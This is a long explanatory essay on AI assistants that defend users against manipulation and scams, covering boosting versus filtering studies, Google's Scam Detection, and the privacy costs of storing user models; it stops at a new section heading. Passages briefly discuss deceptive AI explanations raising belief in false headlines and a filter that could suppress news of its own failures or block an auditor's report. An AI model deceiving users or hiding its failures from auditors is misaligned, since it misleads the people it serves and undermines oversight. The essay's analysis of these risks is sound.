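A defensive assistant could be required to cite a source for every claim. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it was wrong. Verification tools helped restore some skepticism. But a cited source may itself be unreliable. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) report that when they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017.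 The Swiss magazine Horizons reports a test in which a chatbot assessed well-known flawed papers 30 times each without once mentioning a retraction. An assistant could avoid this error by checking a list of retracted papers, but its citations would still not reveal facts it left out.

Presenting the evidence on all sides addresses omission more directly, and it has the best experimental support of these remedies. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), a large amount of accurate, balanced information produced a lasting increase in Republicans' confidence that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud. *Just the facts* likewise found that debunking worked when the AI offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. A defensive assistant can therefore correct false beliefs without arguing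 for a conclusion. But someone has to decide which positions to include, and giving a baseless view as much space as a well-supported one would mislead people in a different way.

A defender that speaks only on request has fewer chances to steer its user. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, people sometimes did better when they chose when to get a second opinion, which lends some indirect support to this design. But David Rand, one of the researchers behind the debunking dialogues, says in Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* that people may not be motivated to look for evidence against their beliefs, though they don't ignore it when they get it. A defender that waits for questions would miss many of the people it could help. It would also still influence unsure users, since they are the ones who ask.

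Independent audits could catch abuses that users can't see. The 2026 experiments showed that outsiders can test how a model behaves when told to mislead people, and found large differences between companies' models. Checking the accuracy of individual claims would not be enough, because a biased defender can still make accurate claims. An auditor could instead give the defender pairs of matched cases, with the names of Fund B and Fund C swapped, and see whether it rebuts one more readily. A larger audit could randomly assign people to use the defender or not, and measure which way their beliefs move on many topics.

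Nobody seems to have audited a defensive assistant in this way. Auditors would have to repeat the tests after every significant update, and they would need access to the version that users get. The errors in the 2024 debunking study took more than a year to come to light, even though its dataset was public.

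## Assistants that teach judgment and assistants that replace it

The debunking dialogues reduced belief in one chosen claim, often for months. Working with an AI may or may not also make people better at judging the next claim themselves. Some assistants try to teach that skill, while others judge claims for the user.

Boosting strengthens a person's own judgment, for example by teaching them to read a sender's address, and the benefit should last after the help ends. Filtering, as in a spam folder, replaces the user's judgment by removing, ranking or answering content before the user weighs it.

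The idea of a boost comes from research on public policy. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, use the word for measures that build people's competence and leave the choice to them. They contrast boosts with nudges, which steer behavior without taking away any option. Automatic enrollment in a pension plan is a nudge that relies on people's tendency to do nothing. A boost works only if people cooperate, so its purpose has to be open and they can turn it down. Stefan Herzog, Anastasia Kozyreva and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen have since worked with Hertwig to apply the idea to the internet.

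Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a test for nudges, which is to remove the help and see what people do. The help was probably a nudge if they return to their old behavior, and more likely a boost if the change persists. The test also works for filters, although a filter isn't quite a nudge because it may remove an option altogether. For a defensive assistant, this means checking what users can do once they no longer have it.

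Whether help has a lasting benefit can depend on whether people learn to do the work themselves. Doctors, patients and lawyers reason better about probabilities when someone restates them as counts, such as 16 correct flags out of 114. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost, because the benefit ends when the restating stops. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to convert probabilities to counts themselves, and the learners' performance hadn't dropped 15 weeks later.

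*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) sets a stricter standard, "delayed unaided judgment". Months after practice and without the assistant, people should accept, reject or suspend judgment on new claims about new topics, as the evidence warrants. Remembering an assistant's verdict on a sports drink is not enough, but someone who has learned to ask whether the study tested the kind of people the claim is about can use that question on other products. Experiments with AI fact-checkers have so far tested people after days or weeks, not months.

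### Glasses that listen for evidence and an AI that asks questions

In 2020, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built an early prototype, the *Wearable Reasoner*, which tells its wearer whether an argument comes with evidence. Bild describes it in *Trust Me, I'm an AI* as a pair of audio glasses linked to a phone, which turns speech into text. A classifier trained on claims and evidence about 58 divisive topics then detects whether the speaker has offered support, with an average accuracy of 90.5%. In one mode the wearer hears only "supported" or "unsupported". In the other, the device also gives a sample of the evidence for supported claims.

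In the experiment, participants heard arguments about divisive issues and rated their agreement, the reasonableness of each argument, and how willing they would be to donate to an organization behind it. When given explanations, they agreed more with claims that came with evidence, and found them more reasonable, than claims that didn't.

That is an improvement only if the evidence is good. The glasses would presumably give favorable verdicts on much of what Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-heavy political chatbots told people, including many of the errors. A newer device by Ranjendran, Danry and colleagues (2026) addresses this by checking claims on the web. It listens to a conversation, gives the wearer a slight vibration and shows a short overview. The web checks should produce better verdicts, but they also leave the wearer less to do.

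*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested leaving the user more to do. Its 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got explanations from an AI that was always right, and some got the relevant information as a question. One statement, reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, was that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions must fail too.

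Participants who got questions from the AI were better at recognizing flawed statements than either of the other groups. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that they were more eager to check other sources. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*, a short summary for managers, gives one rough indication of the size of the effect. Half of participants accepted an argument that blamed video games for aggression because one player had stabbed another, but 70% spotted the flaw when the AI put the point as a question.

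Danry's questions leave the user less to work out, though. Anyone who reads "does it follow that" can guess that the answer is no, and the question also shows where the flaw is. A dishonest AI could ask equally leading questions. Participants also had the question in front of them when they answered, so the experiment measured assisted judgment and can't show whether they would have asked themselves the same question a week later.

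*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a tutor designed to teach people to find the flaw in an argument. It splits an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant, the assumption that connects the two. In the paper's example, someone argues that a candidate is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. The warrant is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. If the student has given no evidence, the tutor asks for some. If there is evidence but the assumption is shaky, the tutor challenges the assumption. If the argument is complete but still flawed, the tutor refutes it.

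Ordinary chatbots do this badly. In a pilot with GPT-4o playing both teacher and student, 53% of the dialogues contained no explicit challenge to the student, and in 90% the teacher relied on a single strategy, which was to suggest a broader context and a balanced view. Twenty people who tried LFTutor rated it above ordinary models. But people's impressions of a tutor are poor evidence of what they have learned, as a longer experiment at MIT illustrates.

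### Four weeks with a persuasive fact-checker

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) adapted the debunking method of Costello and colleagues to news. Participants saw headlines with photographs, half of them real and half AI-generated, and had to say which were which. In each session they first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same four with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged four new items alone. The study started with 105 people, and the analysis covers 67 who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4.

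| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with alone on the same items | +22.4 in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
| Alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (not statistically significant) |
| Alone on new items after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The decline after using the AI came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed.

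The start-of-session figure comes closest to testing what users can do without the assistant, because they had gone two weeks without it. Its 95% confidence interval, from −15.3 to +1.7 points, leaves little room for improvement but doesn't establish a decline. The drop at the end of sessions is much clearer, with a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points either way. But it came right after as many as 36 rounds of conversation, so it may reflect tiredness or a brief habit of leaving the work to the AI, and Rani and colleagues consider both explanations. The experiment also had no group that went through the sessions without an AI, so boredom or harder items in later weeks could account for part of the drop. The experiment is good evidence that the dialogues taught people little, but much weaker evidence that they damaged people's judgment.

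Relying on this AI was also quite sensible, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it misclassified before the experiment. Participants changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they started with a wrong answer, and kept their answer in 99% of those they started with a right one. An assistant that made mistakes would have helped less, and might have given people more reason to stay alert.

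Participants' accounts were more positive than their scores. Eighteen of the 67 began skeptical and ended up trusting the AI more. One complained in week 0 that it hadn't cited its sources, but by week 4 credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories. Average unaided accuracy, however, had not improved. A company that relied on user surveys could easily overestimate how much its filter teaches people.

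Guiding questions from the AI might teach people better, but make them less accurate in the short term. When the AI asked such questions, participants tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and better on new ones afterward (0.29). However, guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation. Rani and colleagues think this may show learning from one session to the next. It could equally mean that the AI asked more questions of people who already judged well. The study also examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few correlations of this size could be due to chance.

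### Other measurements of unaided skill

*Althea* (2026) compares two forms of AI help in fact-checking with two baselines and follows up after ten days. Its subtitle describes a tradeoff between fact-checking and "metalearning", or learning how to check. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compares a chatbot for spotting out-of-context content with simpler corrections in three countries, and has participants work unaided a week later. Its main conclusion, as the title states, is that engaging with a chatbot does not always teach people how to check.

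Skill also suffers in tasks unrelated to misinformation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly gave 191 of 354 people an AI for fraction problems, then withdrew it without warning. On three final problems, the people who had lost the AI did worse than those who had always worked alone, and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The second result is weaker evidence that AI help reduces skill, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

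How an assistant helps seems to matter a good deal. *Verification Learning Theory* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot then did worse on an exam than students who had practiced without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

Teaching without AI often fails to produce lasting improvement too. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, gains in media literacy fade without reinforcement, and an hour of in-person training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. A defensive assistant that taught its user something lasting would do better than many courses.

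### Recognizing advertisements aimed at oneself

A boost can work quickly if it teaches something narrow. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) studied ads that companies tailor to people's personalities. In the first experiment, 284 women in Britain judged whether each of ten beauty ads targeted their own personality type. Half of the ads appealed to extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and half to introverts. Beforehand, one group took an eight-question test of extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. The control group did the same with a test of how they interact with technology. The control group judged 64% of the ads correctly, and the extraversion group judged 90% correctly.

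Part of that gain follows almost automatically from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it matched the participant's result on the extraversion test, and the successful group had just seen that result, so they only had to sort the ads into outgoing and quiet ones.

The second experiment, with 544 people, is more informative because nobody got a result before judging the ads. People who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, about the same as the 70% for people who read about an unrelated trait. People who also answered the questions about themselves were right 83% of the time. Users therefore had to think about where they stood on the trait as well as know that advertisers exploit it.

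Participants judged the ads immediately afterward, so the experiments don't show how long the skill lasts. They also didn't measure whether participants became harder to persuade. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* gives some reason to doubt it, because political ads matched to people's openness to new experiences kept an advantage even when people knew about the targeting. A warning is less involved than an exercise in self-reflection, but people can evidently recognize an attempt at influence and still be swayed by it.

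The exercise has an advantage over every filter because users can learn something about their own personality without telling any company. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that it could be a checklist on a printed flyer.

### Whether relying on a good filter is reasonable

People disagree about whether users lose anything important if their assistant filters persuasion very well but teaches them nothing. The dispute is about epistemic autonomy, or control over how one forms one's beliefs.

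One side compares the filter to a doctor. Patients take pills they can't evaluate, and someone who insisted on judging every prescription from the original research would usually end up sicker. It is reasonable to trust a doctor who has a good record and a license, especially when patients can get a second opinion. If a filter has equally good backing, choosing it is itself an exercise of judgment. Relying on unaided judgment isn't very safe, now that AI can out-argue elite debaters.

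The other side replies that doctors don't control what their patients hear about doctors, whereas a filter that reads everything first could hold back a news story about its own failures. People who judge messages themselves also stay able to notice when something is wrong. A user who stops doing this may become unable to check the filter or to manage without it.

*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) lends this worry some support. Across 589 participants, deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones and increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. A corrupted filter could therefore do more harm if it explained its verdicts. But people believed logically invalid explanations less, so a user who can still follow an argument has some protection.

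Part of the disagreement is about how much people can learn. *Ethics of boost* (2025) describes nudging as somewhat cynical because it takes people's flaws as given, whereas boosting assumes that they can improve. But someone could firmly believe that people can learn and still think that spending an evening studying scams is a waste of time.

Whether users should rely on an assistant's judgment depends mainly on whether they can notice its failures without the skill needed to do its job. Patients can often tell that a treatment has failed without medical training, because the pain hasn't gone away. With scams, missing money shows up on a bank statement. An error in political beliefs may never become obvious, so the case for continuing to practice one's own judgment is much stronger there. An outside auditor could catch some of the assistant's failures, provided that the assistant can't block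 the auditor's report.

### An older user and a flood of scams

An 82-year-old widower who receives 20 scam texts and emails a week, or 1,040 a year, and falls for one in 500 would lose money about twice a year. A course that halved his error rate would still leave him with about one loss a year, and the Indian results suggest that expecting it to halve is optimistic. He would also have to attend the course, remember it and keep up as the scams changed.

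A filter that blocked 95% of the messages would let 52 through. If he stayed as careful as before, he would lose money about once in ten years. If the filter made him careless and he fell for three times the share of the scams he saw, he would still lose money only about once in three years. The scams that get through are probably more convincing, which reduces the benefit, but his error rate would have to rise twentyfold to cancel it.

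The comparison with a doctor fits well here. The widower doesn't need to be able to check the filter himself, because his daughter can spend ten minutes a month looking through the blocked messages and his bank can question an unusual payment.

The opposing argument becomes stronger if the filter changes gradually. Suppose its provider starts letting through offers from insurers that pay for access. The widower takes the lack of a warning as approval and buys a policy he doesn't need. The purchase wouldn't alarm his bank, and his daughter could catch it only if she also reads what the filter let through.

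The filter may also stop working, such as when he changes his phone. Four weeks without it would bring 80 scam messages. At the careless rate, he could expect about 0.5 losses, compared with 0.16 at his original rate. So he needs a fallback, and a simple rule may serve him better than a course in detecting scams. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe small-business owners who learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. This improved their finances more than standard accounting training did. The widower's rule could be never to pay anyone or give out a code because of a message, and to call the bank on the number printed on his card. He can follow this rule even when a scam is too well written for him to recognize, though a patient scammer will try to talk him into an exception.

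A 20-year-old might reasonably choose differently. She has decades to use what she learns, and more of her decisions will probably concern jobs, politics and people, where she won't get a clear record of her mistakes.

### Questions first, verdicts on request and help that fades

An assistant can combine teaching with filtering, for example by asking a question before giving a verdict. If someone receives a pitch for Fund B, the assistant could ask what the fund costs each year and wait for an answer. The evidence that such questions help is mixed. They helped in Danry's experiment, but in *Confirmation bias* (2025), AI-written research questions didn't measurably help people judge an AI's answers on specialist topics. Those questions may have been weak, or may have distracted people from better ideas of their own. A question that points directly at a flaw helps more in the moment but leaves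 less for the user to learn.

Answering an assistant's questions also takes attention. Danry and Maes (2026) argue in *Augmenting Intuition* that people reflect only occasionally, for example when the stakes are high or something feels wrong, and that a tool that prompts reflection has to compete with whatever they were doing. Users would soon stop answering an assistant that asked them twenty questions a day.

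Another design withholds its recommendation until the user asks for it. In the nutrition experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation made better choices but learned nothing, even when they first committed to an answer of their own. They did learn when they got only the explanation and had to decide for themselves. An assistant built on this result would show each fund's fee and say which to buy only if the user asked.

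If the user does ask, the explanation can still teach. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. These improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. For Fund B, such an explanation might begin with last year's 11% return, which is what most people would notice, and then show how poorly one year's return predicts the next.

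The assistant can also help less as the user improves. It might flag and explain every fake delivery notice until the user has recognized ten in a row, then step in on such notices only before a payment. With the user's consent, it could send a harmless imitation every month or so and bring back the warnings if the user fell for it. These tests would also measure the user's unaided skill, which none of the products' satisfaction surveys can do. The widower may instead need more help over time as his memory gets worse.

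Teaching doesn't suit an emergency. If a message demands a bank transfer within the hour, the assistant should stop the payment first and teach the user afterward. Forethought's guardian angel already varies how strongly it intervenes, and the same settings could determine when it teaches.

An assistant that gradually reduces its help as the user learns has to keep a record of which tricks still work on that user, and that record would be valuable to a scammer. Its provider also has to want users to need the assistant less each month, which is unlikely if the provider charges by subscription.

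## Scam-call detection on phones and the privacy cost of a defender

Scam Detection, a Google feature on some Android phones, warns people about suspicious calls and messages. Many scams follow a script, so it can do this with almost no information about the user, and it keeps no record of which tricks work on that person. Manipulation designed for one person is harder to recognize without personal information, but a defender that collects this information creates a new privacy risk.

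### What the phone listens for

When a user turns on Google's Scam Detection, a model on the phone analyzes calls as they happen. If a caller claims to have a parcel and wants the delivery fee in gift cards, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning with buttons to end the call or mark it as not a scam. This example comes from *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, Google's launch announcement of March 2025. Google worked with banks to learn which scams their customers were facing, but it describes the warning signs only in general terms. *Staying One Step Ahead*, Google's update from February 2026, mentions speech patterns common in fraud.

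On the Pixel 9 and later Pixel phones, the model is Gemini Nano, which is small enough to run on the phone. When Google (2024) first released the feature, it promised that the phone would neither store the audio or a transcript nor send them anywhere, so nobody could retrieve them after a call. Call detection is off by default. When turned on, it runs only during calls that could be scams and never during calls with the user's contacts.

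Detection in Google Messages is on by default for conversations with people who aren't contacts. Google treats messages and calls differently because phones already store messages but don't normally keep call audio. The messages stay on the phone unless the user reports a conversation, in which case Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages. Pixel phones also check notifications from many chat apps. According to Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026), the keyboard now also warns users in the United States while they type a reply.

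The people most at risk from scam calls may be the least likely to find the setting that turns detection on. When a user marks a chat message as "Not a scam", detection stops for that conversation for a while, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. A scammer might therefore get a victim to turn off detection by telling them to expect a mistaken warning.

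*Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that scam-call detection was available on Pixel phones in 15 markets at the start of December 2026. Some Samsung phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan also had it. Detection in Google Messages had reached more than 20 countries by February and was being extended to India and Japan.

### How well it works

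Google has not published what share of scam calls Scam Detection catches or what share of legitimate calls it flags, and there seem to be no independent figures for either. Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, says only that the feature is not completely accurate.

The existing figures measure other things. Google says that Android protects people from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. According to a footnote, this counts every call or message that Android blocked or flagged as possible spam or a scam, so the total includes ordinary spam filtering and any false alarms. Google also says that Scam Detection helps millions of users, but doesn't say how it measured this.

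Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which Google commissioned, examined the fraud protections on four phones over a month. Google reports scores of 29 for Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 7 and 23.25 for the iPhone 17 Pro, which came last. The scores reflect which protections a phone has, so a phone could earn points for a scam detector that misses most scams.

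Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, had five large models judge Chinese phone calls after every turn, as a live detector must. Some transcripts came from real calls on video sites. Others were synthetic and included honest calls written around suspicious words such as "payment". The models caught at least 98% of the scams in both sets. But for four of the models, only 70% to 77% of the flags on synthetic calls were correct, which implies that they flagged roughly 30% to 40% of the honest ones. One model flagged a call to rebook a flight when the customer-service agent mentioned a fee.

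When the models judged only finished calls, at least 95% of their flags were correct, but by then a victim may already have sent the money. As a compromise, the models could answer "uncertain" during a call. This made every model's flags on the synthetic calls more accurate, but the share of scams caught fell to between 90% and 98%. The synthetic calls were deliberately hard, and false alarms were rare on the real ones. However, honest calls from a bank or an airline often do involve identity checks and payments.

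Google's rule of ignoring calls from contacts should considerably reduce false alarms. Suppose a user gets 1,000 calls from unknown numbers, 100 of which are scams, and the detector catches 98 of them. If it also flags 5% of the honest calls, it raises 45 false alarms, and 69% of its flags are correct. If it also monitored 4,000 calls from contacts, none of them scams, the same error rate would add 200 false alarms, and 29% of its flags would be correct.

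### Scanning on the phone and wider surveillance

Google demonstrated call scanning in May 2024, months before the first release. The TechCrunch article *Google’s call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, who called the feature "incredibly dangerous" and warned that it "lays the path for centralized, device-level client side scanning". Client-side scanning means checking content on a person's own device, where encryption in transit offers no protection. Whittaker feared that software built to detect scams could soon be used to identify people seeking reproductive care or planning to expose wrongdoing at a technology company.

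In defense of the feature, *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (nadim.computer, 2024) points out that Google's design sends no information about a conversation from the phone to Google, the police or anyone else. It dismisses the cryptographer Matthew Green's similar prediction, that scanning would spread to more invasive uses, as a slippery-slope fallacy.

This is a good answer to the fear that Google is eavesdropping, but it doesn't fully address Whittaker's argument. A phone could analyze every conversation locally and report only the ones that match some pattern, and a software update could change both the patterns and the reporting. The risk depends on how much easier it becomes to expand the monitoring once millions of phones can analyze speech. It probably becomes somewhat easier, because the technology is already in place and governments want technology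 companies to detect illegal content. But expansion isn't inevitable. Apple abandoned a 2021 plan to scan devices for images of child sexual abuse after a backlash over privacy. In its descriptions of Scam Detection up to December 2026, Google still mentions only fraud and spam.

The promise that nothing leaves the phone no longer covers all of Google's scam protection. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new mode in Google Messages that uses larger Gemini models in the cloud to judge conversations with unknown senders. Users have to turn it on, and Google says that even its own staff can't see the data. The purpose is still to catch scams, so this isn't the expansion Whittaker predicted. But it shows that a promise about where the analysis happens can change within two years, and that users need to know which promise applies to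 which feature.

### The person on the other end

When Scam Detection is on, the phone beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes afterward to notify the other person. The beep doesn't ensure that the caller has consented. Many callers won't know what it means, and those who do can only hang up. A scammer who recognizes it can also tone down the script or suggest moving to another app. Google doesn't describe any comparable notice for people who send messages.

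The privacy cost of scam-call detection is mainly a concern for legitimate callers, because the phone has to analyze a call before it can identify a scammer. Many of the people it analyzes will be recruiters, clinic receptionists and delivery drivers. These callers lose little privacy as long as the phone discards their words immediately. Some places require everyone's consent before anyone records a call, and it isn't obvious how such laws apply to software that analyzes speech without keeping it.

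A defender that builds a user model would affect other people much more. If a friend tells the user about her divorce and the defender stores this as background on the user, a company's software holds a record of her private life. She never agreed to this, probably doesn't know the record exists, and can't correct or delete it.

### Manipulation designed for one person

A defender can recognize a typical scam without knowing who the victim is. Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, replaced the names, numbers, places and other identifying details in real Chinese calls with labels for their type. Four large cloud models still distinguished scams from honest calls with 94% to 98% accuracy, about the same as with the full transcripts. They relied on features such as impersonation, urgency and the order of the caller's requests.

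Personalized manipulation may have no such features. Suppose a woman tells a shopping chatbot in March that her mother is ill and that she feels guilty about living far away. An insurer buys this information, and in June its chatbot recommends her a policy "for families who can't always be there". To most customers, this would be ordinary advertising. A defender could recognize it as exploitation only if it knew about the March conversation, and the case would be clearer if it also knew that other customers see a different pitch.

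The detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested on company chatbots also often needed to see what the customer had disclosed, but that information was in the same conversation. A defender needs a stored user model mainly when the persuader learned about the user elsewhere or long ago.

| What the defender would store | How it would help the defender | How it would help a manipulator |
|---|---|---|
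| The user's fears, debts and illnesses | Noticing an offer that plays on one of them | Choosing which one to use |
| What the user told each company or person | Noticing when a stranger makes use of it | Posing as someone the user already trusts |
| Tricks that worked on the user before | Warning about them sooner | Repeating them |
| The history of each relationship | Noticing pressure that builds slowly | Timing a request for money |
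| Offers that other users received | Spotting a pitch aimed at one person | Learning which version sells best |

A manipulator can already learn a good deal about a user without a defender's records. Wachowiak and colleagues review a study in which language models profiled people from online data and used the profiles to write effective phishing emails. But public data are patchy and often wrong, while a defender's records would be detailed and organized around the user's weaknesses. If those records leaked, the user could not change a fear of dying alone the way they could change a password.

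### Ways to protect the information

The safest option for privacy is to keep both the data and the model on the phone. This prevents the provider from looking at the data or exposing it in a breach, but it doesn't protect against someone who gets into the phone. It may also make detection much worse. Wang, Cheung and colleagues compared small models that could run on a phone with cloud models that read either the full call or a version with less personal information.

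| What the detector reads | Accuracy | Scam calls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full call, cloud models | 96–98% | 94–96% |
| Identifying details replaced by labels, cloud models | 94–98% | 92–100% |
| Short summary written by a small local model, cloud models | 86–89% | 72–78% |
| Counts of selected keywords, cloud models | 49–83% | 32–98% |
| Counts of names, numbers and other details, cloud models | 27–53% | 6–16% |
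| Full call, small local models | 62–79% | 50–100% |

Half of the calls appear to have been scams, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The small models made different errors. Gemma 3 4B caught nearly every scam but also flagged roughly 75% of legitimate calls. When Qwen3 4B answered immediately, it flagged only about 10% of legitimate calls but missed half the scams. When it reasoned first, it caught every scam but flagged about 40% of legitimate calls.

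Nobody had trained these small models specifically to detect scams, so the results don't show how Gemini Nano performs. Wang, Cheung and colleagues think such training could help, but say good labeled examples are scarce. The test was also small. Every reported catch rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 scam calls, so gaps of a few points between the cloud models may reflect a difference of only one or two calls.

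Replacing names with labels appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, but the privacy result is less solid than the detection result. The researchers report that this removed 100% of the personal details, but they measured it with the same kind of software that did the removing, which would probably miss the same names again. A transcript without names can also identify someone, for instance by mentioning that she runs the only bakery in her village. The details that identify someone may also be the ones a defender needs to detect personalized manipulation.

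Encrypting the stored data protects it if someone steals the phone or copies a backup, and doesn't make detection worse. The protection stops whenever the defender uses the data, because a language model normally has to read it decrypted. Encryption also fails if a scammer talks the user into giving them access to the phone. Android now makes that harder. Sharma reports that during a call with an unknown number, users can't turn off Google's app scanner or turn on accessibility services, which can give an app extensive control of the phone. In December 2026, Google added developer options to the settings that Android blocks during such calls.

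A defender could also delete its records after a short time, such as 30 days, so that a thief would get one month of someone's data instead of ten years. In the insurance example, however, it would have deleted the March conversation before the offer came in June. A persuader who knew about the limit could wait until the records were gone. The defender could keep short notes and delete the original text, but a note that the user feels guilty about her mother would preserve the most sensitive part of the conversation.

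Secure remote computing tries to combine a large model with the privacy of a small one. According to Google, the new mode of Google Messages encrypts the conversation and processes it in a sealed-off space in the cloud that nobody else can access. This should barely weaken detection, since a large model can read the full text. It protects against dishonest employees and against attackers who break into the company's ordinary systems. But users have to trust the hardware and trust that it runs the software Google describes. Pogorelec reports Google's account, not an independent test. Processing one conversation this way is less risky than keeping a lifelong record on such a machine, as Gwern's personal model would.

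Finally, phones could compare how a persuader treats different people without sharing their conversations. Suppose 1,000 experienced investors and 1,000 beginners ask the same chatbot about Fund B, and each phone checks whether the chatbot mentioned the fee. The phone reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. If a share q of a group heard about the fee, the expected share of "yes" reports is

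r = (3/4)q + (1/4)(1 − q) = 1/4 + q/2,

so a server can estimate q as 2r − 1/2. If the chatbot mentioned the fee to 80% of the experienced investors and 30% of the beginners, about 65% and 40% of the phones would report "yes". With 1,000 phones in each group, the estimates of q would have a margin of error of about 6 points, easily small enough to reveal the difference. Yet nobody could be confident about any one user, because every report might be false.

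This method would work well against a company that hides fees from beginners. It needs many users who face the same persuader, so it would be useless against a persuader who targets one person. Each phone also reveals whether its user is a beginner, unless it randomizes that answer too, which would require even more users. The persuader could distort the result by registering thousands of fake phones. The statistical technique is well established, but nobody seems to have tried it on persuasion.

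### Whether the defender needs a user model

If personal information hardly helps persuaders, a defender gains little by storing it to detect them. In the warden experiment, personality profiles gave the persuader no measurable advantage, and the warden worked without any user model. However, in a study cited by Wachowiak and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive on political topics when it had sociodemographic information about the other person.

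A defender doesn't always need personal facts to counter a persuader who uses them. Google gives the example of Majik B., an IT professional in California who got a call that appeared to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. A Scam Detection warning prompted him to check his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge. What mattered was whether the bank had made the call, and a phone can check that without listening to the conversation. In October 2026, Google announced a feature that does this with several partner banks. If a caller who claims to be from the bank fails the check, Android ends the call.

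Google uses a similar method against scammers who imitate a relative's number and voice. When a contact calls and both people use Google's phone app, the contact's phone sends a silent signal to confirm that the call is real. This feature has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June 2026, though Google hasn't published how many were fake. Identity checks like these intrude very little on privacy, but they cover only participating banks and phones, and they don't protect against a persuader who is honest about who they are, such as the broker who sells Fund B.

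With that broker, a defender could ask the user for the information it needs. "When will you need this money?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the defender can delete the answer after the decision. A permanent user model would save the user from answering again, but much of the information in it would never affect a decision. Asking works less well when someone is already under a scammer's influence, because the scammer may have told them what to say.

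Memory is most useful against slow scams. In romance baiting, a scammer builds a relationship, often for months, before proposing an investment. Google says its newer models detect these scams better in messages, but Scam Detection ignores conversations with contacts. Someone who thinks they have found a partner will probably save the number. A defender could store a few facts on the phone about each new contact, such as the date of the first message, whether the two have ever met, and whether the contact has brought up money. It could then warn the user before the first transfer without storing the user's fears or the text of any messages. Anyone who stole this short record would still learn that the user is attached to someone they have never met.

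## Whom a personal agent from Meta or OpenAI works for

A defender that checks callers, contacts and payments needs access to its user's messages and money. Millions of people have already given that access to a personal agent, an AI that carries out tasks for one user across apps and websites. Two of the most prominent are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Neither company sells its agent mainly as protection against manipulation, but an agent that reads someone's mail and does their shopping is well placed to provide it. People are more likely to use a defender that comes with software they already have than to install a separate one. Both companies also earn money from businesses that want to influence the same users.

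### What the agents do and who pays for them

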